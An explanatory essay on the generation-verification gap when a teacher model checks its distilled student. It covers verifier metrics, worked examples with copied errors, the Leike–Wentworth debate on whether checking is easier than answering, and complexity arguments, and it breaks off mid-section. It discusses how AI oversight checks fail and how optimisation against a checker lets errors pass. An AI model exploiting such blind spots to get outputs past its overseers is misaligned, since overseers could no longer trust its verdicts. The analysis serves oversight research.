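# The generation-verification gap when a teacher model checks its student

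## The teacher, the student and the check

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small model that is cheap to run and keeps much of a large one's ability. Language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, can be distilled in several ways. A developer can have the teacher answer a large set of questions and train the student on the answers. The developer can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token, so the student learns from its own attempts.

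After training, the teacher is an obvious choice to check the student's work. It is usually the stronger model, costs less than a human reviewer, and can read everything the student writes. It receives a question and a proposed answer and returns a verdict of right or wrong. To reach the verdict, it may look for faults in the answer, or it may re-solve the problem and compare results. Researchers call a model that gives verdicts a verifier, and the model whose answers it judges a generator or solver. The generation-verification gap is, loosely, the difference between what a model achieves by answering and what it achieves with the help of such verdicts. Authors measure this gap in more than one way.

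Using a teacher to check its student is difficult because students learn their teachers' mistakes as well as their skills. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, fine-tuned teachers to close a list one item too early when writing JSON, a common data format. The students almost never made this mistake on their own, but they picked it up under some training settings. A copied error is one like this, which the student learned from a teacher that makes it too. A student's own error is one that the teacher does not make on the same question, such as an arithmetic slip that the larger model would have avoided. Two models can also share a mistake because they learned from the same web pages, so showing that an error was copied requires comparing the student before and after distillation.

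Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different tries. An occasional error is one the teacher makes on only some samples of a question, and a settled error is one it makes on nearly every sample. The difference matters for checking because a teacher with an occasional error sometimes produces a right answer to compare with the student's wrong one, while a teacher with a settled error rarely does.

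Residual assurance is the protection that the teacher's check still gives once the student has copied some of the teacher's errors. Copying would not weaken the check if the teacher rejected copied errors as reliably as the student's own. If the teacher accepted copied errors as readily as right answers, the check would remove only the student's own errors.

### Mentors who show and mentors who judge

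Residual assurance is relevant to safety proposals in which an agent acts alone on the cases it can handle and refers doubtful ones to a mentor. For example, a doctor might supervise an automated diagnostician, or a human driver might supervise a robotic car. When the mentor's job is to review what the agent proposes, the arrangement relies on the mentor being able to spot the agent's mistakes.

The formal work on mentors mostly avoids that assumption, though this has drawbacks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a long sequence of situations and in each one either acts or asks. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding one altogether. They assume throughout that an action the mentor shows to be safe in one situation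 is probably safe in a similar one. They prove that, even with this assumption, an agent must in general either ask constantly or accept that a catastrophe is nearly certain. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its regret approaches zero.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. When asked, the mentor shows the action it would take. The mentor need not be good, because the agent is judged only against it. An agent that repeated all the mentor's mistakes would therefore have zero regret.

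Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, reach a similar result by a different method. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of how a demonstrator behaves. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose. It therefore acts alone where the models agree and asks where they differ. The main theorem is that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. In their toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients who leave if the recommendations drift from their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in some 33,000 steps, and no client left. However, the demonstrator in that example always judges the clients' tastes correctly.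 The theorem doesn't limit mistakes that a demonstrator makes regularly, because they aren't unlikely events. The models will also come to agree on those mistakes, and the imitator will then make them without asking.

In both designs the mentor acts and never has to judge the agent's actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare their own agent, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, with one whose mentor vetoes dangerous actions. They think the veto is better when the mentor can be trusted to recognise risky actions, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they warn that a mentor may never take a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may still fail to see the danger when the agent proposes it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in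 *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the same warning about mentors who intervene at will.

They worry about actions too strange for the mentor to assess, which in the terms used above are the agent's own errors. Distillation adds the opposite problem, where the wrong answer is familiar to the teacher because it would have given that answer itself.

### Measuring the check

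Five quantities describe a verifier's performance, and four of them depend on the answers it judges as well as on the verifier. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas in a study of 37 models that answer questions and judge one another's answers. The instructions call the judging model a teacher evaluating a student's answer, but this is only wording, since the study sorts pairs by model family and not by whether one model trained the other.

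Generator accuracy, written *a* below, is the share of questions that the student answers correctly. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts; the papers usually write "false positive rate". Its counterpart, *t*, is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Verifier accuracy is the share of all proposed answers that the verifier judges correctly, whether by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one:

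verifier accuracy = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are in fact right:

precision = (a × t) / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Verifier gain is how much more often the accepted answers are right than the student's answers taken as a whole:

verifier gain = precision − a

Lu and colleagues devised verifier gain to predict the benefit of rejection sampling, in which the student answers a question repeatedly until the verifier accepts. They tested the prediction on all 144 solver-verifier pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per question and keeping the last attempt if the verifier accepted none. The observed improvement followed the prediction, more closely with ten attempts than with three. They assume that the solver has some chance of answering each question correctly. This assumption fails when a student gives the same wrong answer on every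 try, and resampling cannot help in that case.

When a teacher reviews each answer once, verifier gain has a simpler interpretation that does not need the assumption: how much better the accepted answers are than the full set of answers. It does not count the correct answers that the teacher rejects, so a very strict verifier can have a large gain while accepting very few answers.

Many accounts of the subject instead compare verifier accuracy with generator accuracy. A verifier that accepts every answer has *t* and *f* both equal to 1, so by the formula its accuracy is exactly *a*, the generator's accuracy. If a model judges 80% of answers correctly and gets only 70% of questions right, this shows that it checks better than a verifier that accepts everything, but not that it is better at checking than at answering.

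Comparing verifier accuracy with generator accuracy fails altogether on hard questions. If a student is right 30% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer scores 70%, which is 40 points above the student's accuracy. A verifier that accepts one answer in five at random scores 62%, but its precision is 30%, the same as the student's accuracy, so its gain is zero.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, guard against this by subtracting the score that a verifier would get by always giving the likelier verdict. A verifier therefore has to exceed 90% accuracy to score above zero if one proposed answer in ten is wrong, and 50% if half are wrong. They also note that difficulty depends on the choice of wrong answers. Rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London". Copied errors are more like "London", because each was plausible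 enough for the teacher to produce it. A false acceptance rate measured on carelessly made wrong answers would therefore understate how often the teacher accepts copied errors.

### A worked example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Of its 300 mistakes, 180 are copied errors and 120 are its own. The teacher accepts 95% of the right answers, 30% of the student's own errors and 70% of the copied errors. These numbers are hypothetical. The higher rate for copied errors is an assumption, though Lu and colleagues found that strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves.

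| Student's answers | Number | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Student's own errors | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| Copied errors | 180 | 126 | 54 |
| All | 1,000 | 827 | 173 |

The teacher judges 803 answers correctly, 665 right and 138 wrong, for a verifier accuracy of 80.3%, which is 10.3 points above the generator accuracy of 70%. The correction that Davidson and colleagues propose doesn't change this gap, because 70% of the answers are right and always giving the more likely verdict, "right", would also score 70%. Of the 827 answers the teacher accepts, 665 are right, for a precision of 80.4% and a verifier gain of 10.4 points. The check is worth having, as these measures indicate, but the teacher still accepts 126 of the 180 copied errors.

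Had the teacher accepted 30% of the wrong answers of both kinds, only 54 copied errors would have passed. Precision would have been 88.1% and verifier accuracy 87.5%. The check would have removed 210 of the 300 wrong answers instead of 138. Copying therefore lets 72 more wrong answers through in this example, and the benefit the check still provides is its residual assurance. In the worst case, with copied errors accepted at the same 95% rate as right answers, precision would fall to 76.3%. The check would still raise precision by about 6 points, almost entirely by catching the student's own errors.

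The overall false acceptance rate is 162 out of 300, or 54%. This is an average of the 30% rate for the student's own errors and the 70% rate for copied errors, weighted by how many of each the student makes, so it changes when the mix changes. Suppose further training removes 80 of the student's own errors but none of the copied ones, leaving 780 right answers, 40 errors of its own and 180 copied errors. The teacher accepts right answers and each kind of error at the same rates as before, but its overall false acceptance rate rises to 62.7% and verifier gain falls from 10.4 points to 6.3. The check has weakened, although the answers that pass are still better than before, at 84.3% right.

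The check also increases the share of copied errors among the student's wrong answers, from 60% before the review to 78% among those that pass it. A second review of the accepted answers by the same teacher would catch few of these errors if the teacher tends to repeat its verdicts.

The pooled figures don't show any of this. To separate the rows of the table, an evaluator needs an answer key and the teacher's own answers to the same questions, preferably several per question to distinguish occasional errors from consistent ones. Agreement between teacher and student can't replace the key, because they agree on copied errors as well as on right answers.

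### Two quantities under one name

In the technical literature, "generation-verification gap" has at least two precise meanings, which point in opposite directions. Davidson and colleagues note that authors use the term loosely, and they sort the cases by what the verifier has to check. Some gaps concern facts, where recognising a name is easier than recalling it. Others concern computation, where for many problems a solution is easier to check than to find. A third group concerns taste, where a model may prefer writing that it could not have produced. This classification does not settle what number to report.

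Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as an improvement. They were studying self-improvement, in which a model answers questions, judges its own answers and then trains on the ones it liked. For a generator *f* and a verifier *g*,

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's verdicts) − J(f)

where J is the average score of the answers, and reweighting means making the answers that the verifier rates highly more likely and the others less so. If the verifier simply accepts or rejects, reweighting comes down to discarding the rejected answers. The generator and the verifier may be the same model or two different ones, so the definition also fits a student with its teacher as judge.

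In their example, the model calculates how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. It gives five answers, of which three are right ($10) and two are wrong ($6 and $8). The verifier accepts two of the right answers and the $8 one, and rejects the rest. Accuracy is 60% (three in five) before filtering and 66.7% (two in three) after, so the gap is 6.7 points.

Comparing accuracies can also make a verifier look less useful than it is. In the same five-answer example, the verifier judged three answers correctly, so its accuracy is 60%, equal to the generator's. But the share of right answers is higher among those it accepted than among all five. Verifier accuracy exceeds generator accuracy when the verifier rejects a larger number of wrong answers than right ones. Precision exceeds generator accuracy when the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Here the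 verifier rejected one of each, so the accuracies are equal, but it accepted two-thirds of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its precision is higher than the generator's accuracy.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible.

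Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the gap as a shortfall. A model answers each question K times, and some method then picks one of the K answers. Pass@K is the share of questions for which at least one of the K answers is right, which is the score that a perfect selector would reach. The success rate is the share of questions for which the method picks a right answer. Their gap is

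Pass@K − success rate

and a plainer name for it is the selection gap. It is zero when the selector never misses a right answer that was there to find.

For the babysitting question, Pass@5 is 100% because at least one of the five answers is right. A random pick from the three accepted answers is right two times in three, so the selection gap is 33.3 points. The improvement, as Song and colleagues measure it, is 6.7 points. Together they make 40 points, the difference between the accuracy of an unfiltered answer (60%) and that of a perfect selector (100%). A better verifier increases the improvement and reduces the selection gap by the same amount. A large generation-verification gap is therefore good in Song and colleagues' paper, where it means that verification improves on unfiltered answers, and bad in the other paper, where it means that verification lags behind generation.

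The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be wide. *Weaver*, a blog post by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen that accompanies the paper, reports that the model Llama 3.3 70B answered 42.9% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly on its first try. Taking its most frequent answer out of 100 raised this by 2.6 points to 45.5%, which was 37.3 points below the 82.8% that a perfect selector would have reached.

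Guessing inflates the selection gap, though. The science questions are multiple choice, so a model that spreads 100 guesses over a few options will hit the right one on most questions without knowing anything. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a Pass@100 of 95.2% on the same set, higher than the larger model's, and a selection gap of 64.5 points. This is probably because its answers were less consistent, not because it had more knowledge that a good selector could recover.

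Both of these gaps leave out questions on which the student gives the same copied error in every sample. Discarding some of those samples cannot raise the student's accuracy on the question, so the question adds nothing to the improvement. Pass@K also counts the question as a failure, so it adds nothing to the selection gap either. Both gaps would therefore be the same whether the teacher rejected all of these answers, which would help its user, or accepted them all and let the mistake through every time. Precision and the false acceptance rate would differ between the two cases, provided that someone has counted the copied errors separately.

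## The case that checking is easier than answering

Optimism about a teacher model's ability to check its student rests on the general claim that judging work takes less ability than producing it. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), defended this claim in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). "Evaluation is easier than generation", he wrote, calling it "a very general principle that holds across many domains". Football fans can tell which side is winning without being able to play professionally. Buyers can compare smartphones that they could not build, and companies judge their employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

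Leike gives numbers for one example, peer review at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree on 62.5% of them, and committees with the same mistaken idea of good work would agree on their mistakes.

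Leike was writing about people who supervise AI systems, often with help from other AI systems. He reasoned that because checking is easier than answering, an evaluator can supervise a system about as capable as itself. A teacher seems even better placed, since it is usually more capable than its student.

In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike described a language model that points out a possible bug in another model's code. The human reviewer then only has to look at that line, which is much easier than finding the bug. Checking therefore has two steps, finding a fault and confirming it, and the principle that checking is easier than answering is most convincing for confirming. A teacher that reviews a student's answer without help has to do both.

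Leike's post also cites a measurement of models judging their own answers. OpenAI researchers compared how well a model separates flawed answers from sound ones with how well it describes the flaws when asked for a critique. A large difference would mean that the model can detect flaws that its critiques leave out. The difference was surprisingly small, although it did not shrink in larger models, so the models seem to report most of the flaws they can detect. But the comparison leaves out flaws that a model cannot detect, which may include its settled errors.

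Leike himself lists exceptions to the principle. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. Work designed to mislead the evaluator may also be much harder to judge. Checking is difficult, too, when a model has a reliable intuition that a large number is prime but can't show it. Leike proposes rejecting whatever comes without evidence and accepting the loss of some correct work. A teacher could apply this rule to its student, but a student can copy its teacher's reasons along with the answer, so a copied error may come with evidence that the teacher finds convincing.

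Leike has since been careful about the claim's scope. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he applied it to "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reported little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, despite much work on them during 2025. A 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes fuzzy tasks as ones that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It warns that automated research on such tasks will contain errors nobody detects. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that the claim holds in general.

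### Which tasks are easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a narrower claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Crosswords and Sudoku puzzles are his simplest examples. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do, and some take far longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

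Preparation can make checking easier. A competition math problem is trivial to mark once the marker has an answer key, and test cases make many programming problems similarly easy to check. But if the teacher model writes the key itself, the key will include the teacher's consistent errors, and the teacher will mark the student right for repeating them.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five properties that make a task suitable:

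- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A solution takes seconds to check.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality as well as pass or fail them.

A teacher that reviews short answers can meet the conditions on speed and volume for almost any task. The dispute is over whether its verdicts track the real quality of the answers. A teacher that accepts copied errors fails this condition because it consistently rates those answers too highly. Averaging over many answers reduces random noise but not this bias.

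### A small Sudoku and the class NP

A small Sudoku puzzle shows the asymmetry. The solver must fill a 4 × 4 grid so that every row, column and 2 × 2 corner box contains the numbers 1 to 4. Dots mark the blanks.

| Row | Puzzle | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | · 2 · 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 2 | · · 1 · | 3 4 1 2 |
| 3 | · 1 · · | 2 1 3 4 |
| 4 | 4 · · · | 4 3 2 1 |

There are 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, ways to fill the 11 blanks, though a good solver rules out nearly all of them early. Checking an answer only requires comparing five clues and reading four rows, four columns and four boxes. The proposed answer keeps all the clues, and its rows and boxes are correct. But the third column has two 3s and the fourth has two 4s, because the solver swapped the last two numbers in the third row. A standard 9 × 9 puzzle with 51 blanks has about 5 × 10⁴⁸ possible fillings, but a checker has only 27 rows,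 columns and boxes to read.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes the contrast precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if some procedure solves every instance in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size. It is in NP if every "yes" instance has a proof that some procedure can check within such a time. For Sudoku, the question is whether the grid has a solution, and the filled grid is the proof. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Sudoku on grids of any size is one of these problems.

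NP includes all of P, and therefore many problems where checking is no easier than solving. It also guarantees quick checking only for "yes" answers. If a student claims that a large puzzle has no solution, the teacher may have no short proof to check and may have to search for a solution itself. The belief that P and NP differ concerns the hardest instances as problems grow, so we can infer little from it about any single question of ordinary size.

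The definition also requires only that a checking procedure exists, not that a given teacher will carry it out correctly. Suppose a teacher ignores the columns when solving the small puzzle above and produces the wrong answer in the table. If its student gives the same answer and the teacher also ignores the columns when checking, it will accept the answer, even though a full check is easy.

### Verifying without being able to answer

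Complexity theory deals with problems and procedures rather than language models. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model can rank right answers above wrong ones while remaining almost unable to produce a right answer.

Their result concerns reward models, which give each answer a score. Any language model can serve as one if its score for an answer depends on how much the probability of writing that answer has changed during training:

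score = β × ln(probability now / probability before)

Here β is a fixed positive number, and "before" refers to the model at the start of its training as a reward model. Razin and colleagues call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if, on every question in a task, it scores each right answer at least δ higher than each wrong one. Such a model never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, which is a much stricter standard than the verifiers described earlier must meet.

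Their theorem is that a model can meet this standard even if its chance of writing a right answer has grown by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). To prove it, they construct such a model:

1. Start with the original model's probabilities and multiply the probability of every right answer by exp(δ/β). Leave the wrong answers alone.
2. The probabilities now add up to more than 1, so divide them all by their total, Z.
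3. Every right answer now scores δ − β ln Z, and every wrong one scores −β ln Z. The difference is exactly δ.
4. Since Z is greater than 1, dividing by it can only reduce the probability of a right answer, so that probability has grown by at most exp(δ/β).

This factor does not depend on how hard the question is. If a model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly and δ/β is 2, its chance after training may be no higher than about 7.4 in a million.

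The construction works even for a model that strongly tends towards a particular mistake. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 0.1% of the time. With δ/β again equal to 2, the construction raises the right answer to about 0.73% and lowers the wrong one to about 59.6%. The model still makes the mistake most of the time, but it scores the right answer above the wrong one. A tendency to make an error therefore does not logically prevent a model from recognising that error.

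However, the construction starts from the full set of right answers, so the theorem proves that such a verifier can exist but not that training will produce one. Training can also make a wrong answer score higher than the right one. If it raises the wrong answer's probability from 5% to 60% and the right one's from 1% to 2%, the wrong answer scores higher because its probability has grown twelvefold and the right one's only twofold. This may happen with a teacher that acquired an error in training.

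Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment with Pythia-1B, a small language model. Each question described a graph (a set of points joined by lines), and the task was to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained the model on pairs of routes, only one of which was correct. On new graphs, it scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of pairs, but it could not produce a single correct cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on.

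This is good evidence that training can teach a model to check without teaching it to answer. However, the researchers labelled the pairs correctly and built the wrong routes into the data, so the experiment does not test how well a model judges its own mistakes when nobody supplies the labels. The method also depends on exact wording, because raising the score of one answer may not change, or may even lower, the score of another answer with the same meaning. The theorem also does not cover the right-or-wrong verdicts that a teacher usually gives after reading an answer.

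### Finding a chain of deductions and checking one

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument that applies more directly to a model reading a worked solution. It treats a long deduction as a route through a network, where each point is an intermediate conclusion and each link is a valid step between them. Solving the problem means finding a route from the premises to the conclusion. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming separately that each link exists, because a deduction is valid if all its steps are.

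A verifier can check all the steps at once, because no step's check depends on the result of another. Feng and colleagues use this to place checking in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can do such a computation with a fixed number of layers. Finding the route is outside TC⁰ if certain complexity classes differ, as researchers widely believe. When a conclusion may need several premises at once, finding a route is as hard as any problem in P.

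The difference here is smaller than in the Sudoku case. An ordinary program can find a route quickly, and the difficulty is finding one in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A model that writes out its working gets another pass for every token it writes, so this limit matters less. The paper's experiments do not test the argument, because the model in them scores a candidate answer by adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and never checks its steps. Even so, the scores that most helped a model choose among its own answers usually came from another model.

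The argument also depends on where the valid steps come from. If the question states them, as when a puzzle lists its rules, the verifier can compare each step with the text. If the model learned them in training, it compares each step with what it has stored, which Feng and colleagues assume is correct. A teacher that has stored a false step will use it when solving a problem and approve it when a student uses it. For example, a teacher may have learned that a number which divides a product must divide one of the factors. This is true of prime numbers but not of 6, which divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9. The teacher can then match every step of a student's proof to a stored step and still accept a false conclusion.

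### What the arguments need before they cover a teacher

Together, these arguments suggest that a teacher may make a mistake when answering a question and still notice it when a student does the same. To solve a problem, the teacher must find an approach and carry out every step correctly, but when checking the student's answer it can concentrate on whether each step is right. If the teacher originally went wrong because it pursued the wrong approach or miscopied a number, it has a good chance of catching the same mistake in the student's work.

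This inference also requires that the teacher's mistake came from a step that its check either skips or gets right the second time. That is plausible for a misplaced digit in a long calculation, but it fails for a false rule, a wrong fact or a misreading of the question that affects both the teacher's solving and its checking. The complexity arguments do not establish this premise, because they concern procedures that always work correctly. An ideal verifier rejects every wrong answer, whether the error is copied or the student's own.

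Even if checking is generally easier than answering, that would not ensure protection against errors the student copied from the teacher. In the worst case of the 1,000-answer example, the teacher's check was useful overall but gave almost no protection against these errors. Commenting on *Alignment is not solved*, one reader similarly argued that science corrects its errors because different groups make different ones, and that this breaks down when one model, or a few closely related ones, do all the work.

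A teacher that checks an answer by solving the problem again loses the entire advantage of checking over answering, because it repeats the steps that led to the mistake the first time. Suppose it rejects the student's answer whenever its own new answer differs. If the teacher makes a given error on 30% of its attempts at a question, it will catch the same error in the student's answer 70% of the time. If it makes the error on 95% of its attempts, it will catch the student's error 5% of the time, and it will reject a correct answer at least 95% of the time.

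## The case that a teacher misses the mistakes it would make itself

John Wentworth objects to Leike's principle, arguing that the intuition behind it comes from people who think a lot about P and NP and so get used to problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. But NP is by definition the class of problems with easily checked solutions. The theory therefore supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

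His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running for ever. This is easy, since a single instruction that prints a word will do. Checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because no procedure gives the right answer for every program.

One commenter gave the more ordinary example of multiplying two large primes. Anyone with a computer can do it, but there is no known quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who made the number knows the primes, and checking becomes easy once they share them. A student that copied its answer from the teacher has no such private knowledge, so these examples refute the general principle but don't show that a teacher will fail.

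Another commenter defended a limited version of the principle, arguing that checking never has to be harder than solving because a checker can always ignore the submitted answer and solve the problem itself. But when the student has copied the teacher's error, this method is the most likely to repeat it.

### Household goods and air conditioners

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expects people to delegate much alignment work to AI systems. Wentworth traces the disagreement to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify, which he thinks is wrong even for the objects in his house. He expects that if he picked a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed when buying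 it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

An earlier post, *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, describes a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window. That air came from the room, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Buyers feel the cool air from the machine and rate it highly. In the discussion of the later post, Wentworth adds the example of a badly placed screen. People adjust their necks without thinking, and when their necks hurt hours later, they don't connect the pain with the screen.

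One commenter objected that these examples address a different claim, because checking can be hard and still be easier than making. The commenter argued that somebody who misses a refrigerator's flaws would find it even harder to build a better one. Another commenter thought the post misdescribed Christiano and accused Wentworth of going from "some important properties are hard to verify" to "most are". Wentworth replied that one such property is enough if survival depends on it.

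A teacher's check does not have to meet that standard, because catching half of the copied errors is better than catching none. But one feature of Wentworth's examples carries over to distillation. The air conditioner buyer fails because they don't know what to pay attention to, and the same ignorance would spoil an air conditioner they designed themselves. Likewise, the teacher that ignored the Sudoku columns when solving ignored them again when checking.

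### Replies, and a student with no intent to deceive

One reply to the halting example is that a checker can refuse difficult cases. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet the order with a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a decision about what counts as tall. The customer can refuse that pile and ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets an obscure one can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

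This works when the checker knows that it is unsure. Another commenter distinguished answers that a reviewer doubts and can ask to have explained from answers that the reviewer confidently approves after overlooking something. A student's own error may well look odd enough to raise doubt, but one copied from the teacher is less likely to, because the teacher would have written the same thing. Asking for another answer also helps little if the student keeps repeating the mistake.

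Wentworth replied that the difficulty appears mainly when someone optimises against the checker, even if only implicitly. In software security, he said, verifying that a program is secure is harder than writing a secure one. His opponent agreed, but noted that an attacker has to hide only one flaw while the defender must search everywhere, and that a specific claim about a flaw is usually easy to confirm. The opponent had looked at entries to the underhanded C competition, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks easy to recognise once somebody pointed them out.

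A student that merely copies its teacher does not search for answers that will get past the teacher, so its errors are easier to catch than deliberate deception. But a developer can accidentally create some of the same pressure by letting the student answer repeatedly until the teacher accepts, or by training it further on accepted answers. In both cases, the wrong answers that remain are the ones the teacher failed to catch. A copied error may be easy to confirm once someone points it out, but a teacher working alone has to notice it first.

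Several commenters also pointed out that Wentworth compares writing one program with judging all programs. No general method can decide whether a program halts, but a reviewer can see immediately that a program without loops or recursion will. A fairer counterexample would be a particular program that is easier to write than to recognise as halting.

This reply also applies to teachers. A teacher has to judge only the answers its student gives, and nothing in the theory of computation prevents it from rejecting the wrong ones. Whether it does depends on how hard those answers are for that teacher to judge, and distillation affects which wrong answers the student gives.

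### Conditioning on the teacher's own errors

A student can copy errors only on questions that the teacher gets wrong at least some of the time. If a teacher always answers nine-tenths of the questions correctly, every copied error comes from the remaining tenth. How well the teacher verifies answers to the other nine-tenths therefore doesn't show whether it will catch copied errors.

The quantity that does is a conditional probability:

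r = P(teacher rejects the answer | the answer is wrong, and the teacher would give it itself)

"Would give it itself" means that the teacher tends to produce the answer when it sees only the question. The condition also covers mistakes that teacher and student learned separately from the same web pages. The teacher should find these as hard to catch as copied errors, because its verdict depends on the answer, not on how the student learned it.

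To see how *r* enters the average, let *s* be the share of the student's wrong answers that the teacher would give itself, and *r₀* the share of its other wrong answers that the teacher rejects. As before, *a* is the student's accuracy and *t* the share of right answers that the teacher accepts. Then

verifier accuracy = a × t + (1 − a) × [(1 − s) × r₀ + s × r]

Consider a hypothetical teacher that accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 95% of the wrong answers it would not give itself, but only 2% of the wrong answers it would. An evaluator tests it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, taking the wrong ones from unrelated models. If the teacher would itself give 5% of those wrong answers, its verifier accuracy is 94.2%. Always giving the same verdict would score 50% on this test, so the result looks excellent even though *r* is only 0.02.

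The same teacher then reviews its own student, which is right 90% of the time and shares 60% of its mistakes with the teacher. The teacher's false acceptance rate rises from about 10% in the test to about 61%. About one in 16 of the answers it accepts is wrong, compared with one in 177 if they shared no mistakes.

Verifier accuracy on the student's answers is also a weak indicator of the problem. The teacher scores 92.1%, and it would score 97.7% if it caught shared errors as well as it catches the others. Missing every shared error can lower verifier accuracy by at most (1 − a) × s, the share of all answers that are shared errors. This maximum usually shrinks as the student improves, so verifier accuracy becomes less informative about *r*.

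*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects that researchers judge model checkers by average performance, "which can hide systematic failures". It proposes a limit on the probability of accepting each false claim, with no averaging over tasks. An earlier method bounds the error rate for new cases that resemble the labelled ones, but a teacher could satisfy such a bound and still accept the same false claim every time it appeared.

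There are two reasons to expect distillation to raise *s*. Training a student to match a teacher's predictions passes on the teacher's systematic errors, as *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes, and also removes many mistakes the student would otherwise have made. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports evidence from small physics classifiers that identify sprays of particles, rather than from language models. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher, although distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

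Errors also become harder to catch as the model that makes them improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models judged their own and one another's answers, and detected the errors of stronger models less often. Weaker models made more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a verifier can reject without knowing the right answer. A student that improves through distillation would make fewer of these errors, so its improvement would lower *r₀* as well as raise *s*.

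None of this proves that *r* is low. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) gives the most plausible reason why it might be. "Verification is not universally easier than generation", Gutiérrez writes, because some false claims break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, while others take as much expertise to detect as the right answer takes to produce. A teacher can catch the first sort of error even in work it might have written itself, but it lacks the knowledge to avoid or detect the second.

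### Asking the same teacher again

A developer who doubts one verdict may ask for several and keep only the answers that pass every time. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the standard calculation. The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and an acceptance multiplies them:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (t / f)

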